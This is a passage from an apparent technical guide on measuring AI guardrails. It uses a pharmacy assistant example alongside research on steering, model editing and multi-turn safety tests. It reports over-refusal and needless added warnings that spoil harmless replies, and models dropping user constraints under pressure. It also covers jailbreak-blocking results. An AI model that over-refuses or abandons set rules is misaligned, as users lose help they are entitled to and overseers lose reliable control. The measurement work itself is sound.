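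The pharmacy might use four grades: a clean referral, a referral that hints at the answer ("I'd be careful, but ask our pharmacist"), a ruling with a referral, and a ruling alone. Only the clean referral should pass, because the pharmacy's rule forbids rulings and a hint is a weak ruling. The pharmacy should set this cut-off before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that favours the guardrail it already likes.

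### One sample or several

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a referral on one run and a ruling on the next. Running each conversation once gives a fair estimate of average adherence, but it doesn't show whether a guardrail always fails on the same few questions or occasionally fails on all of them.

Running each conversation several times shows the difference. The average over all runs still estimates adherence. A stricter score counts a conversation only if *every* run adheres:

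all-k adherence = triggering conversations in which all k runs adhere ÷ all triggering conversations

Suppose the pharmacy runs each question five times and average adherence stays at 96% for the strict guardrail and 85% for the selective one. If each guardrail fails on the same questions every time, the stricter scores are also 96% and 85%. If every question is equally likely to fail on each run, they fall to 0.96⁵ = 82% and 0.85⁵ = 44%. Real results should lie between these extremes. Consistent failures are easier to fix because a developer can see what the failed questions have in common. Scattered failures matter more if customers often ask again when they don't like the answer.

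A score that counts a rule as broken if any of several attempts breaks it can't be compared directly with an average over replies. When Varshney and colleagues sent GPT-4o a single prohibited request together with the policy, 0.2% of its replies were explicit violations. When another model planned whole conversations to induce violations, GPT-4o broke 25.1% of the rules in at least one of five attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 5.6% per attempt would produce that figure. That is still far above 0.2%, but a good part of the apparent increase comes from the change in counting.

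### Several guardrails in one prompt

A similar effect appears when a prompt contains many guardrails and a run passes only if the model follows them all. Mu and colleagues used this scoring in their stress test, the text-adventure game with up to 20 if-then rules. Each rule required the model to include specific text when the player took a certain action. They triggered each rule with one message, in random order, and checked the replies with simple code. They ran every model 100 times for each number of rules.

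The test contained no attacks or conflicting instructions, so the growing number of rules seems to have been the main reason pass rates fell towards zero. Part of the fall occurs because a run passes only if the model follows every rule. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of them in 77% of runs with five rules, about the average in the study's real prompts, but in only 36% with 20. At 80% per rule, it almost never follows all 20. A model can therefore have a pass rate near zero and still follow most of its rules most of the time, so a tester should also report adherence for each rule.

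The models in the stress test date from early 2025 or before, and even then they differed, with the reasoning model o3-mini doing particularly well. A newer experiment suggests that long lists of rules remain a problem. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint without peer review, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules that code can check, such as word counts and required words. At 80 rules, no model produced a single reply that satisfied them all. This is an even harsher score, since 97% adherence per rule would give a perfect reply only 9% of the time. Eliav's rules also all apply to the same reply, while in the stress test each message triggers one rule. The experiment therefore can't show how current models would handle 20 if-then guardrails. (Several guardrails may also wear away neutral replies together, which neither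 test measured.)

### When the guardrail fires too late

In a long conversation, a guardrail can fail by triggering too late. Suppose a customer mentions warfarin in her first message and asks about ibuprofen in her fourth. The assistant tells her that one tablet is fine, and refers her to a pharmacist only when she asks about a second. A tester who only checks whether the conversation contains a referral would pass it, even though the referral came one reply too late.

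Tan and colleagues define three measures for their guardrail, which they call a gate. They applied them to five-turn conversations, where a turn is one user message and its reply.

- The *trigger rate* is the share of all conversations in which the gate fires at least once.
- The *mean trigger turn* is the average turn at which it first fires, counting only conversations in which it fires.
- The *early-stop rate* is the share of all conversations that end before the fifth reply, because the gate blocks everything after it fires.

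For the version that checks each reply after the assistant writes it, the values were 48.5%, turn 1.84 and 48.1%. The 48.5% trigger rate is close to the maximum because the researchers specified which users were potential victims, and the gate skipped them. It fired on about 97% of the manipulators. When the researchers withheld that information in tests on two models, the gate wrongly blocked 7.6% and 5.2% of the victims.

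The mean trigger turn should be reported with the trigger rate, because a gate that catches only the most blatant manipulators, all on their first message, would have a perfect mean of 1 and miss everyone else. The mean also counts from the start of the conversation, even when the gate shouldn't fire until later. In the benchmark, the first message only describes the relationship, and the requests for help come later. For the pharmacy, a better measure would be the delay, which is the turn at which the guardrail first fires minus the turn at which its condition first holds. The delay should be zero. A positive delay means that at least one ruling may have gotten through before the guardrail fired, and a negative one means that the guardrail fired while the conversation was still neutral.

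Tan and colleagues designed the gate to catch manipulation that builds up slowly. It gives each turn a risk score r and keeps a running total c, which fades by 15% per turn:

cₜ = max(0, 0.85·cₜ₋₁ + rₜ)

The gate fires if the turn's own score reaches 5, if the running total reaches 6, or if it detects certain serious signs, such as a false identity. Two turns that score 4 each would pass individually, but together they give 0.85 × 4 + 4 = 7.4, so the gate fires on the second. In practice, a version without the running total fired just as often, because manipulators' turns typically scored 13 to 15. The benchmark apparently contains few cases of slow manipulation, which the total is meant to catch.

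Tan and colleagues scored harm separately from whether the guardrail fired. Averaged over eight assistants, harmful help to manipulators fell from 78.9% to 10.1%. The 10.1% comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-14B, which stayed at 79.6%, while the other seven were below 1%.

A model can also follow a guardrail at first and break it later, which a test of only the first triggered reply would miss. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tests whether models keep to a user's constraints while developing an idea over several turns. The judge scored each turn from a transcript cut off at that point, so later replies couldn't influence the label. When the user applied pressure, Gemini Flash-Lite broke the constraints in 42.1% of runs on the first turn, 78.9% on the second and 86.8% on the fifth. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21.1%. Both models could still recall the constraints when asked. A pharmacy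 customer who answers a referral with "just tell me yes or no" applies the same kind of pressure, so the tester should require adherence in every reply where the rule applies.

### When the trigger arrives in pieces

Sometimes no single message meets the condition. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, studied such cases with three mental health support workers. They wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. In the *concentrated* version, all five signs appear in message 21. In the *dispersed* version, they appear one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The user's messages are otherwise the same, so a difference in the replies comes from how the signs are spread.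 They ran each version 30 or 100 times per model.

A model judge rated the reply to message 21 on a five-level scale: no acknowledgement, empathy only, gentle signposting (suggesting that the user might seek support), firm signposting (telling the user to seek it), and dealing with the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had set the level they expected in each scenario, and the lower level became the standard when they disagreed.

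| Model | At least gentle signposting: concentrated → dispersed | Support workers' standard met: concentrated → dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% → 71% | 59% → 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% → 31% | 41% → 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% → 68% | 39% → 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% → 57% | 26% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% → 91% | 68% → 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → 87% |

Four models signposted help much less often when the cues were dispersed, but the support workers' expectations hardly changed. Only one worker lowered the expected level, and only in one scenario. A guardrail can also fire without the reply meeting the standard for adherence. With dispersed cues, GPT-5.5 offered at least gentle signposting in 71% of conversations but met the standard in only 3%, because the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios.

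The study measures the models' own trained behaviour without comparing it to a version that lacks it, so the figures show adherence, not gain. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt, so consumer apps may respond differently. The judge saw only the exchange at message 21, so a model that had suggested seeing a doctor at message 11 and didn't repeat the suggestion would count as failing. This could exaggerate the drop for dispersed cues.

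The pharmacy can use the same design while avoiding that last problem. It would write some triggers in two versions, one with warfarin and ibuprofen in the same message and one with several unrelated messages between them, and have the judge label every reply from the point where the condition first holds. If most of the selective guardrail's 30 misses were in the spread-out versions, the guardrail would probably be reading only the latest message.

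## How can one tell whether neutral replies stayed the same?

A judge can score a triggering conversation from the reply and the rule alone. In a neutral conversation, the rule doesn't prescribe any behaviour, so the judge also needs the baseline's reply to the same messages and a standard for how similar the two replies must be. That standard can be anywhere from very loose to very strict.

| Standard | How to check it | What it misses |
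|---|---|---|
| The reply is not a refusal | Search for refusal phrases, or ask a judge | Needless referrals, vague answers, added warnings |
| The guardrail's behaviour is absent | Ask the judge the same questions as for adherence | Every side effect other than that behaviour |
| Quality is no lower | Grade both replies | A different answer that earns the same grade |
| The content is materially the same | Compare the two replies side by side | Changes of tone, and changes that appear only in some runs |
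| The distribution of replies is the same | Compare probabilities, or many replies from each version | Very little, but it also picks up harmless changes |

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant what ibuprofen is for. The baseline replies, "It relieves pain and swelling and brings down a fever. People often take it for headaches, period pain and sprains." With the strict guardrail, the assistant replies, "It relieves pain and brings down a fever. It can be dangerous with some other medicines, so check the leaflet before you take it."

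The second reply isn't a refusal and doesn't send anyone to a pharmacist, so it meets the two loosest standards. It may well meet the third too, since a grader might like the warning as much as the examples it replaced. But the content has changed, so a customer with a swollen ankle no longer learns that ibuprofen could help, and a nervous customer may decide not to buy it.

### Looking for refusals and referrals

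Counting refusals is easy and finds the worst failures, but it only suits guardrails that refuse. If a guardrail does something else, the tester has to look for that instead. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to bring up a topic, such as the NBA, only when the user's message opens with a certain code. They give sample replies from one of these models to a question about whether language models are smart. The reply was yes when a wrong code came before the question, and "it depends" when there was no code. Neither reply mentions basketball, so both pass a check for the trained habit, even though they answer the question differently. The wrong code may have caused the difference, or it may be chance, and checking for basketball doesn't show which.

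A guardrail can also affect behaviour that nobody thought to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering three open models towards one behaviour affected others, using a list of 67 behaviours. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour might change a second one a lot, while steering towards the second hardly changed the first. If the pharmacy steered its assistant towards referrals, the assistant might also become more apologetic or less willing to recommend a sunscreen, and searching its replies for referrals would not reveal either change.

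### Grading quality

Grading replies reveals when they have become vague, rambling or wrong, whatever the cause. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 Chat 7B, a small and now very old model, and tested it on MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 questions with follow-ups on subjects such as roleplay, maths and coding, and GPT-4 grades the replies. Steering strong enough to make the model safer also lowered its grades, in some cases by about one point, which the researchers consider roughly equivalent to halving the computing power used to pre-train it.

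Grades are less useful when the reply has changed without getting worse. The two ibuprofen replies, for example, might both earn 7 out of 10. General questions can also miss damage limited to one subject, so the pharmacy would have to grade replies to its own neutral conversations.

### Comparing the content

Preservation counts only *material* changes, so it uses the fourth standard. The judge reads both replies and decides whether the differences between them could change what a customer learns or does. "We close at 5 on Sundays" and "Sunday closing time is 5 pm" are materially the same, but they wouldn't be if one added that the medicines counter closes at 4. The pharmacy should settle borderline cases before the judging starts, for example by deciding that an added greeting never counts as a material change and an added warning always does. The judge shouldn't know which version wrote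 which reply, and the order of the replies should vary in case the judge tends to favour the first.

For a filter that only allows or blocks messages, the tester can count the blocked replies. If the guardrail works through a system prompt, training or steering, the tester has to read the replies with and without it, and one pair may not be enough. A single comparison will usually miss a warning that a strict guardrail adds in only one run out of three.

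### Comparing probabilities with KL divergence

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A tester who has access to these probabilities can compare them directly, without waiting for a rare reply to turn up. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln(P(w) / Q(w))

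P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that two versions of the model assign to the word w, and the sum runs over all possible words. If both versions assign every word the same probability, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. Otherwise the divergence is positive.

Suppose a customer asks whether ibuprofen is a painkiller, and the reply can only be "Yes" or "Possibly". The baseline gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Possibly" 0.1. The strict guardrail makes the assistant more hesitant, so it gives each word a probability of 0.5.

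KL(baseline‖guardrail) = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The first term is positive because the guardrail makes "Yes" less likely, and the second is negative because it makes "Possibly" more likely. The first gets more weight because the baseline usually replies "Yes". Half the time, a tester who ran each version once would get the same word from both and might conclude that nothing had changed.

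Putting the guardrail's version first changes the result in the same example from 0.37 to 0.51. This order weights each word by how often the guardrail's version produces it, so the result becomes very large if the assistant starts saying things the baseline almost never said, such as a new warning. With the baseline first, the result becomes very large if the assistant stops saying things the baseline usually said. A guardrail can cause either change, so it makes sense to calculate the result in both orders.

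In 2021, researchers who edit facts in models were already using KL divergence to check that unrelated replies stayed the same. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021) describes a way to correct single answers, for example so that a model names Boris Johnson instead of Theresa May as the UK's prime minister. A good edit should also carry over to rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?" without changing the answer to a question about which team Messi plays for. The paper calls this last property *locality* and defines an edit as local if the KL divergence between the original and edited models is small on average over unrelated inputs.

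In their experiments, however, Mitchell and colleagues report a looser measure called *drawdown*, which is the loss of accuracy on other questions or, for models that continue a text, the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text). Accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. In one example, they corrected a model's answer about the president of Mexico, and the model then gave the president's name for the vice president as well. Its accuracy didn't fall, because its earlier answer about the vice president was also wrong. That model got only about 25% of its questions right, so three-quarters of its answers could in principle change without any drawdown. The vice-president question is also a near neutral, which their tests of locality would rarely include because they picked the unrelated inputs at random.

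KL divergence can also serve as a penalty during training, to keep a new behaviour from spreading beyond its condition. Goel and colleagues trained their models on messages with the correct code, a wrong code, or no code. For messages with the correct code, they used the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model reproduces the reply about basketball. For the other messages, they used the KL divergence between the model in training and the original.

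loss = (1 · loss with correct code + 1 · KL with wrong code + 5 · KL with no code) / 7

Six-sevenths of the weight therefore goes to keeping replies unchanged, and most of that goes to messages with no code. The weights don't measure how much each part influences training, because the ordinary loss and the KL divergence can differ greatly in size. The pharmacy could copy this design with a question about warfarin and ibuprofen, one about warfarin and milk, and one about opening hours.

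Stickland and colleagues first trained the model so that its probabilities on ordinary questions under steering stayed close to those of the original model without steering, then used it with steering switched on. Steering still worked on jailbreaks, which they attribute to the training questions not including any. Their best version reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 1.5%. As in the work on editing facts, the training target was stricter than the reported measure. GPT-4 graded the replies almost as highly as before, but the model could have reached that score even if many of its replies had changed.

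KL divergence has two practical drawbacks for judging a finished guardrail. It requires probabilities from both versions, which a company that rents its model may not get. It also doesn't account for meaning, so replacing "Hello" with "Hi" adds as much to the divergence as replacing "200 mg" with "400 mg" if the probabilities shift by the same amount.

### Comparing many replies

A tester who can see only the replies can still estimate how far apart the two distributions are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers of companies that host other developers' models, who may want to know whether the host has altered the model to save money. The test collects several replies to each prompt from both versions and scores the similarity of every pair. The score that worked best in their simulations counts the positions at which two replies have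 the same token. The tester then calculates

difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose two baseline replies to the same question match at 30% of positions on average, and two replies written under the guardrail also match at 30%, but a baseline reply and a guardrail reply match at only 20%. The difference is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the two versions behaved identically, all three similarities would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. Because chance variation means it would rarely be exactly zero, Gao and colleagues also calculated it 1,000 times with both sets of replies drawn from the original model. They treated a difference as real if fewer than 5% of these calculations gave a difference at least as large.

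With 25 prompts and 10 replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected further training, even when the test prompts were unrelated to that training. After a model was trained for one pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

That result is a reason not to use the strictest standard as a pass mark. If the pharmacy trains a guardrail into the model's weights, the distribution of replies will probably shift a little everywhere, even for questions about opening hours, and most of those shifts won't matter to a customer. Passing the test doesn't prove much either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports using it on unofficial resellers of well-known models and cautions that a pass doesn't certify a reseller as honest, because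 the test covers only the samples it was run on. If the pharmacy ran it only on questions about opening hours, a pass wouldn't show whether replies about taking warfarin with milk had stayed the same.

### Guessing which version wrote a reply

The guessing test that the pharmacy borrowed to check its triggers and near neutrals for differences in style can also compare two versions of an assistant. Wang and colleagues, who call it *response classifiability*, gave the original model and the altered one the same school-level maths problems. They kept only problems that both solved, so that the replies differed in their reasoning but not in whether they were right. They convert the judge's accuracy d, measured on a balanced set of 100 questions, to a score:

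naturalness = 2 · (1 − d), with a maximum of 1

An accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance, therefore gives a score of 1, 75% gives 0.5, and 100% gives 0.

Asking a judge to identify which model wrote a reply can reveal changes that grades mostly hide. Wang and colleagues tested 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. On MT-Bench, these models kept 85.7% of the original's score on average. Their naturalness averaged only 46.7%, which means the judge identified the author about 77% of the time. However, a judge can identify the author from habits that no customer would care about. For example, some of the medical models in the same study learned a terse style from their training data and wrote half as many lines of reasoning as the original.

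The method also works badly when a guardrail changes few replies, even if those changes are serious. The strict guardrail changes 10% of neutral replies, so if a judge sees 50 replies from each version, about 5 of the guardrail's will be recognisable. A perfect judge would spot those 5, attribute the rest to the baseline, and be right 55 times out of 100. Random guessing does at least that well almost one time in five. Response classifiability is therefore better than side-by-side comparison at finding a slight change that runs through every reply, such as a new tone, but worse at finding a large change in a few replies.

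### The noise floor

Side-by-side comparison can pick up differences that the guardrail didn't cause, because two runs of the unchanged baseline don't always give materially the same reply. The baseline might mention sprains in one run and leave them out in the next. The judge may also be inconsistent. To measure this noise floor, the pharmacy runs the baseline twice on its 400 neutral conversations and has the judge compare the two sets of replies. It then lowers each guardrail's result by the share of reply pairs that the judge marked as different.

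| Compared with the baseline's first run | Replies that differ, of 400 | After subtracting the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, second run | 24 (6%) | |
| Strict guardrail | 64 (16%) | 40 (10 points) |
| Selective guardrail | 28 (7%) | 4 (1 point) |

The pharmacy used this method to calculate preservation of 90% for the strict guardrail and 99% for the selective one. Without the second baseline run, the selective guardrail would have scored 93%, and the pharmacy would have blamed it for 24 differences that would probably have occurred anyway. The judge should see all three comparisons mixed together, because a judge who knows that both replies came from the baseline may be more inclined to call them the same.

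The noise floor depends on what the tester counts as a difference. Two baseline runs will almost never differ if the tester looks only for refusals, but they will differ nearly every time if the tester requires identical wording, which would hide the guardrail's effect. Gao and colleagues point out a related problem with exact matching, which is that a small sample may not contain two identical replies. Their repeated draws from the original model serve the same purpose as the pharmacy's second run, but produce a range of chance differences instead of a single figure.

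Subtraction is only an approximation. It treats the guardrail's changes and the random differences as if they always fell on different conversations, but they can coincide, and the judge marks each reply as different only once. If the two are independent, and the judge always notices a change that the guardrail caused, the correct formula is

share changed by the guardrail = (observed difference − noise floor) / (1 − noise floor)

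For the strict guardrail this gives (0.16 − 0.06) / 0.94 = 10.6%, and for the selective one 1.1%. Both results are close to what simple subtraction gives, but the gap grows with the noise. With a noise floor of 40% and an observed difference of 50%, subtraction gives 10 points and the formula gives 16.7%.

Run-to-run variation and the guardrail's changes may not be independent either. Long answers about medicines probably vary most from run to run, and a guardrail about medicines is also most likely to alter them. In the extreme case, the strict guardrail changed all 24 replies that would have differed anyway, so it is responsible for the full 64, or 16%. Subtraction understates the guardrail's effect when the two overlap in this way. Chance can also shift the result in either direction. It could easily account for the selective guardrail's entire apparent effect, because another run of the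 baseline might also have differed in 28 conversations.

The pharmacy can get a clearer answer about a particular conversation by running it several times with each version. If the warning about other medicines appears in none of five baseline replies and in all five replies under the strict guardrail, the guardrail is almost certainly the cause. That takes ten runs per conversation, so the pharmacy might do it only for the 64 that the judge marked as different.

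### When the changed reply is better

Preservation counts every material change against the guardrail, even an improvement. A guardrail that improved 40 replies would get the same 90% as one that made 40 worse. This can seem unfair, since the warning about other medicines might keep a customer from harm, and a pharmacist might prefer that reply to the baseline's.

The pharmacy can deal with this by reporting the amount of change and its direction separately. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define a measure of direction, the expected difference in utility:

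utility impact = E[U(y) − U(y′)]

Here y is the reply without the guardrail, y′ is the reply with it, U is a score that suits the application, and E is the average. A positive result means that the guardrail made replies less useful on average, and a negative one means that it made them more useful. They keep this measure separate from the rate at which guardrails reject harmless content. Their tables of results leave it out and instead list F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms in one number, and the delay that each guardrail adds.

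Utility impact can't replace preservation, because gains and losses cancel out in the average. If a guardrail lowers one reply from 8 points to 4 and raises another from 4 to 8, the average change is zero, even though both customers got a materially different answer.

For the strict guardrail, a judge could pick the more helpful reply in each of the 64 pairs that differ. Suppose the judge prefers the baseline's reply in 46 pairs and the guardrail's in 18. Random differences should favour each side about equally, so subtracting the noise floor of 24 removes about 12 from each count. That leaves about 34 replies that the guardrail made worse and 6 that it made better, which is 40 changed replies (10%) and a net loss of 28 (7%). The net loss needs no correction for noise, because subtracting the same number from both counts leaves their difference unchanged (46 − 18 = 34 − 6).

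The 6 better replies should still lower preservation, because the guardrail was supposed to leave those replies unchanged. If the pharmacy likes the warning about other medicines, it can add that warning to the assistant's ordinary instructions. The warning then becomes part of the baseline, and customers will keep getting it even if the pharmacy later rewrites or removes the guardrail.

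## Why does raising one number tend to lower the other, and by how much?

Suppose the pharmacy puts a filter in front of its assistant that scores each message on how much it resembles a question about combining two medicines. Any message that scores above a threshold gets the stock referral. If every triggering message outscored every neutral one, a threshold between the two groups would give 100% on both numbers. But the two groups' scores overlap. "Doctor says no ibuprofen with warfarin, can I return the packet?" names both medicines and may score higher than "warfrin + nurofen ok??". If it does, any threshold low enough to catch the misspelled question also catches the refund question.

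A simple model shows how much the overlap in scores lowers one number when the other is raised. In it, the scores of neutral messages follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0, and those of triggering messages follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Triggering messages caught | Neutral messages that set off the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
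| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches another 34 of every 100 triggering messages and misfires on another 14 of every 100 neutral ones. Lowering it again, from 1 to 0, catches only 14 more and misfires on 34 more. The rate of exchange at a threshold t is the height of the triggering curve at that point divided by the height of the neutral curve:

points of adherence gained per point of preservation lost = e^(2t − 2)

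This is 7.4 at a threshold of 2, exactly 1 at a threshold of 1, and 0.14 at a threshold of 0. So even for a single filter, the preservation lost for a given gain in adherence depends on the current threshold, and the loss is greatest when removing the last few misses.

Now suppose the pharmacy buys a better filter, one that recognises misspelled brand names and ignores questions about refunds. Its neutral scores are still centred on 0, but its triggering scores are centred on 3. With a threshold of 2, it catches 84% of triggering messages and misfires on 2.3% of neutral ones. The old filter could reach either figure at some threshold, but not both at once. A filter's threshold determines where it falls on a curve of possible results, and the curve itself improves when the two groups of scores are further apart.

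In this model, the distance between the two centres can be calculated from any point on the curve:

distance = z(adherence) + z(preservation)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is 1 and z(97.7%) is 2. Every row of the table gives a distance of 2, and the better filter gives 1 + 2 = 3. With real data the distance is only a rough guide, because scores rarely follow two bell curves of equal width and a guardrail can spoil neutral replies without firing. It still helps to distinguish a better guardrail from one that is merely stricter or more lenient.

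### A threshold in practice

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025) varied a real threshold of this kind in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. They worked on correcting facts in a model, the problem for which Mitchell and colleagues measured locality. Their method stores each correction with a vector that represents the original question. It applies the correction to a new question if the distance between that question's vector and the stored one is below a limit. Ideally, the correction applies to every rephrasing of the original question and to no others.

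With a tight limit, unrelated prompts nearly always kept their old answers, but few rephrasings got the new one. As the researchers loosened the limit step by step, more rephrasings got the new answer and gradually fewer unrelated prompts kept their old ones.

The two groups overlap because the vectors depend heavily on shared words. "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can lie closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own rephrasing, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In T5-small, a small and old language model, an unrelated prompt with similar wording was closer to the original question than a true rephrasing in 46% of test cases, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The researchers then trained a small extra network to map the vectors into a new space, where rephrasings move together and unrelated prompts with similar wording move apart. The share fell to 6.4% in T5-small and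 from 11% to zero in Llama 2 7B.

Counting how often a neutral prompt scores higher than a triggering one measures the overlap without using a threshold. In the bell-curve model, this happens 8% of the time when the centres are 2 standard deviations apart and less than 2% of the time when they are 3 apart.

Comparing two methods at one threshold each is less informative. On Llama 2 7B, an older method called GRACE kept 99.7% of unrelated answers but carried the correction over to only 0.2% of rephrasings, while the new method scored 86.9% and 90.6% respectively. Rizwan and colleagues attribute GRACE's scores to a very tight threshold. A looser one could probably have caught many more rephrasings, since they were closer than lookalikes in 89% of cases even before the extra training. So we can't tell from its two scores how much of the gap comes from worse vectors and how much from a badly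 placed threshold.

### Steering everything, or only what meets the condition

Adding the same steering vector to a model's internal state in every conversation also produces this trade-off, even though the method has no threshold of its own. To get a vector for refusal, researchers typically average the internal states for prompts that the model refuses, average those for prompts that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The model tends to refuse when its state lies far enough in that direction. Adding the vector moves the states for triggering and neutral prompts towards refusal by the same amount, which has roughly the same effect as lowering the model's threshold for refusing.

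*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe example of this trade-off. On Llama 3.1 8B, unconditional steering blocked every jailbreak tested, across seven kinds of attack, but compliance with the safe questions in *XSTest* fell from 92.4% to 4%. The damage to unrelated requests was much smaller, with accuracy on a set of school maths problems falling from 81% to 65%. The measured harm from the same vector therefore depends on how closely the neutral prompts resemble the triggering ones.

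Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method of Lee and colleagues, puts a threshold back in, using a second vector, c, to control when steering turns on. To find c, they recorded the model's states for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, then took the direction in which the states varied most. For each new prompt, the method calculates the cosine similarity between the state h and its projection onto c, which measures how closely h lines up with c. Steering turns on when the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, such as below 0.048 in the seventh layer of Hermes 2 Pro. They searched over layers and thresholds for the combination that best separated the two sets of prompts.

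With this switch, Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Changing θ changed how many prompts the model refused, but Lee and colleagues didn't explore this further, so their results give only one point on the curve for each model.

They did find evidence that the distance between the groups matters. In another experiment, they made models respond to one topic and refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is further in meaning from the other topics. The harmless prompts in the main test were also far from the harmful ones, since they were general instructions such as naming two countries that use the euro. The test therefore contained few near neutrals, if any, and the 2.4% is a result for something like ordinary traffic.

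Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, has no switch. It calculates a different push for each prompt by multiplying the state by a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λ·Δh

The matrix has to make Δh close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones, while λ sets the strength. One matrix can do both. Suppose, for example, that each state consists of two numbers, and the second is always 0 for harmless prompts, as in (3, 0) or (5, 0), and 1 for harmful ones, as in (3, 1). A matrix that multiplies r by the second number makes Δh zero for harmless prompts and r for harmful ones.

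Mathematicians call the directions that harmless prompts never use the *null space*. Real states contain thousands of numbers, so AlphaSteer treats the directions that harmless prompts use least as unused, which makes the push on harmless prompts nearly zero rather than exactly zero. A regression then finds the matrix that comes closest to producing r for known harmful prompts while using only these directions.

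| Model | Attacks blocked: no steering → unconditional → AlphaSteer | Utility: no steering → unconditional → AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 100% → 91.9% | 67.1 → 29.1 → 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% → 100% → 97.3% | 77.6 → 19.7 → 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% → 99.4% → 98.2% | 63.8 → 2.4 → 62.4 |

The utility score averages four tests: *XSTest*'s safe questions, a set of general instructions and two sets of maths problems. AlphaSteer gives up a few points of blocking but keeps almost all the utility. Increasing its strength λ improved blocking and hardly changed utility, whereas the older steering methods lost utility as they blocked more.

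In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, none of the three models solved any of the maths problems with CAST on, although Llama still complied with 90% of *XSTest*'s safe questions. Sheng and colleagues think the switch mistook maths for attacks. A test made up only of near neutrals would have missed this. However, they were running a competitor's method, and their version of it may not have been the best one. When another team later ran CAST on the same Llama model, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that includes maths, fell by only 0.07 points. The total failure at maths therefore probably came from how the switch was set.

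### PatchBench: harmless prompts right next to the harmful ones

That other team was Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, who tested steering methods on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. They treat a guardrail as a repair for a specific failure. To find failures, they sent 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and kept 50 cases per model in which it gave usable harmful help. A language model then wrote 29 prompts around each failure, for a total of 30:

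| Prompts | Number | What a good repair does |
|---|---|---|
| The original harmful prompt | 1 | Refuse |
| Harmful variants: 10 paraphrases, 2 translations, 3 changes of punctuation, 1 with the letter case inverted, 3 with spelling or grammar mistakes | 19 | Refuse |
| Harmless prompts with the same structure | 5 | Don't refuse |
| Harmless prompts with the same harmful words | 5 | Don't refuse |

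For each failure, the *correction* score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the *preservation* score is the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. This is the loosest standard of preservation, because any reply other than a refusal counts. The 50 failures give 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per model. A classifier that agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample marks the refusals.

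The researchers compared unconditional steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer. AdaSteer calculates two strengths for each prompt, one for a push towards refusal and one for a push away from it, meant to keep harmless prompts from being refused. Each cell below gives correction, then preservation.

| | No steering | Unconditional | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
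| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 |

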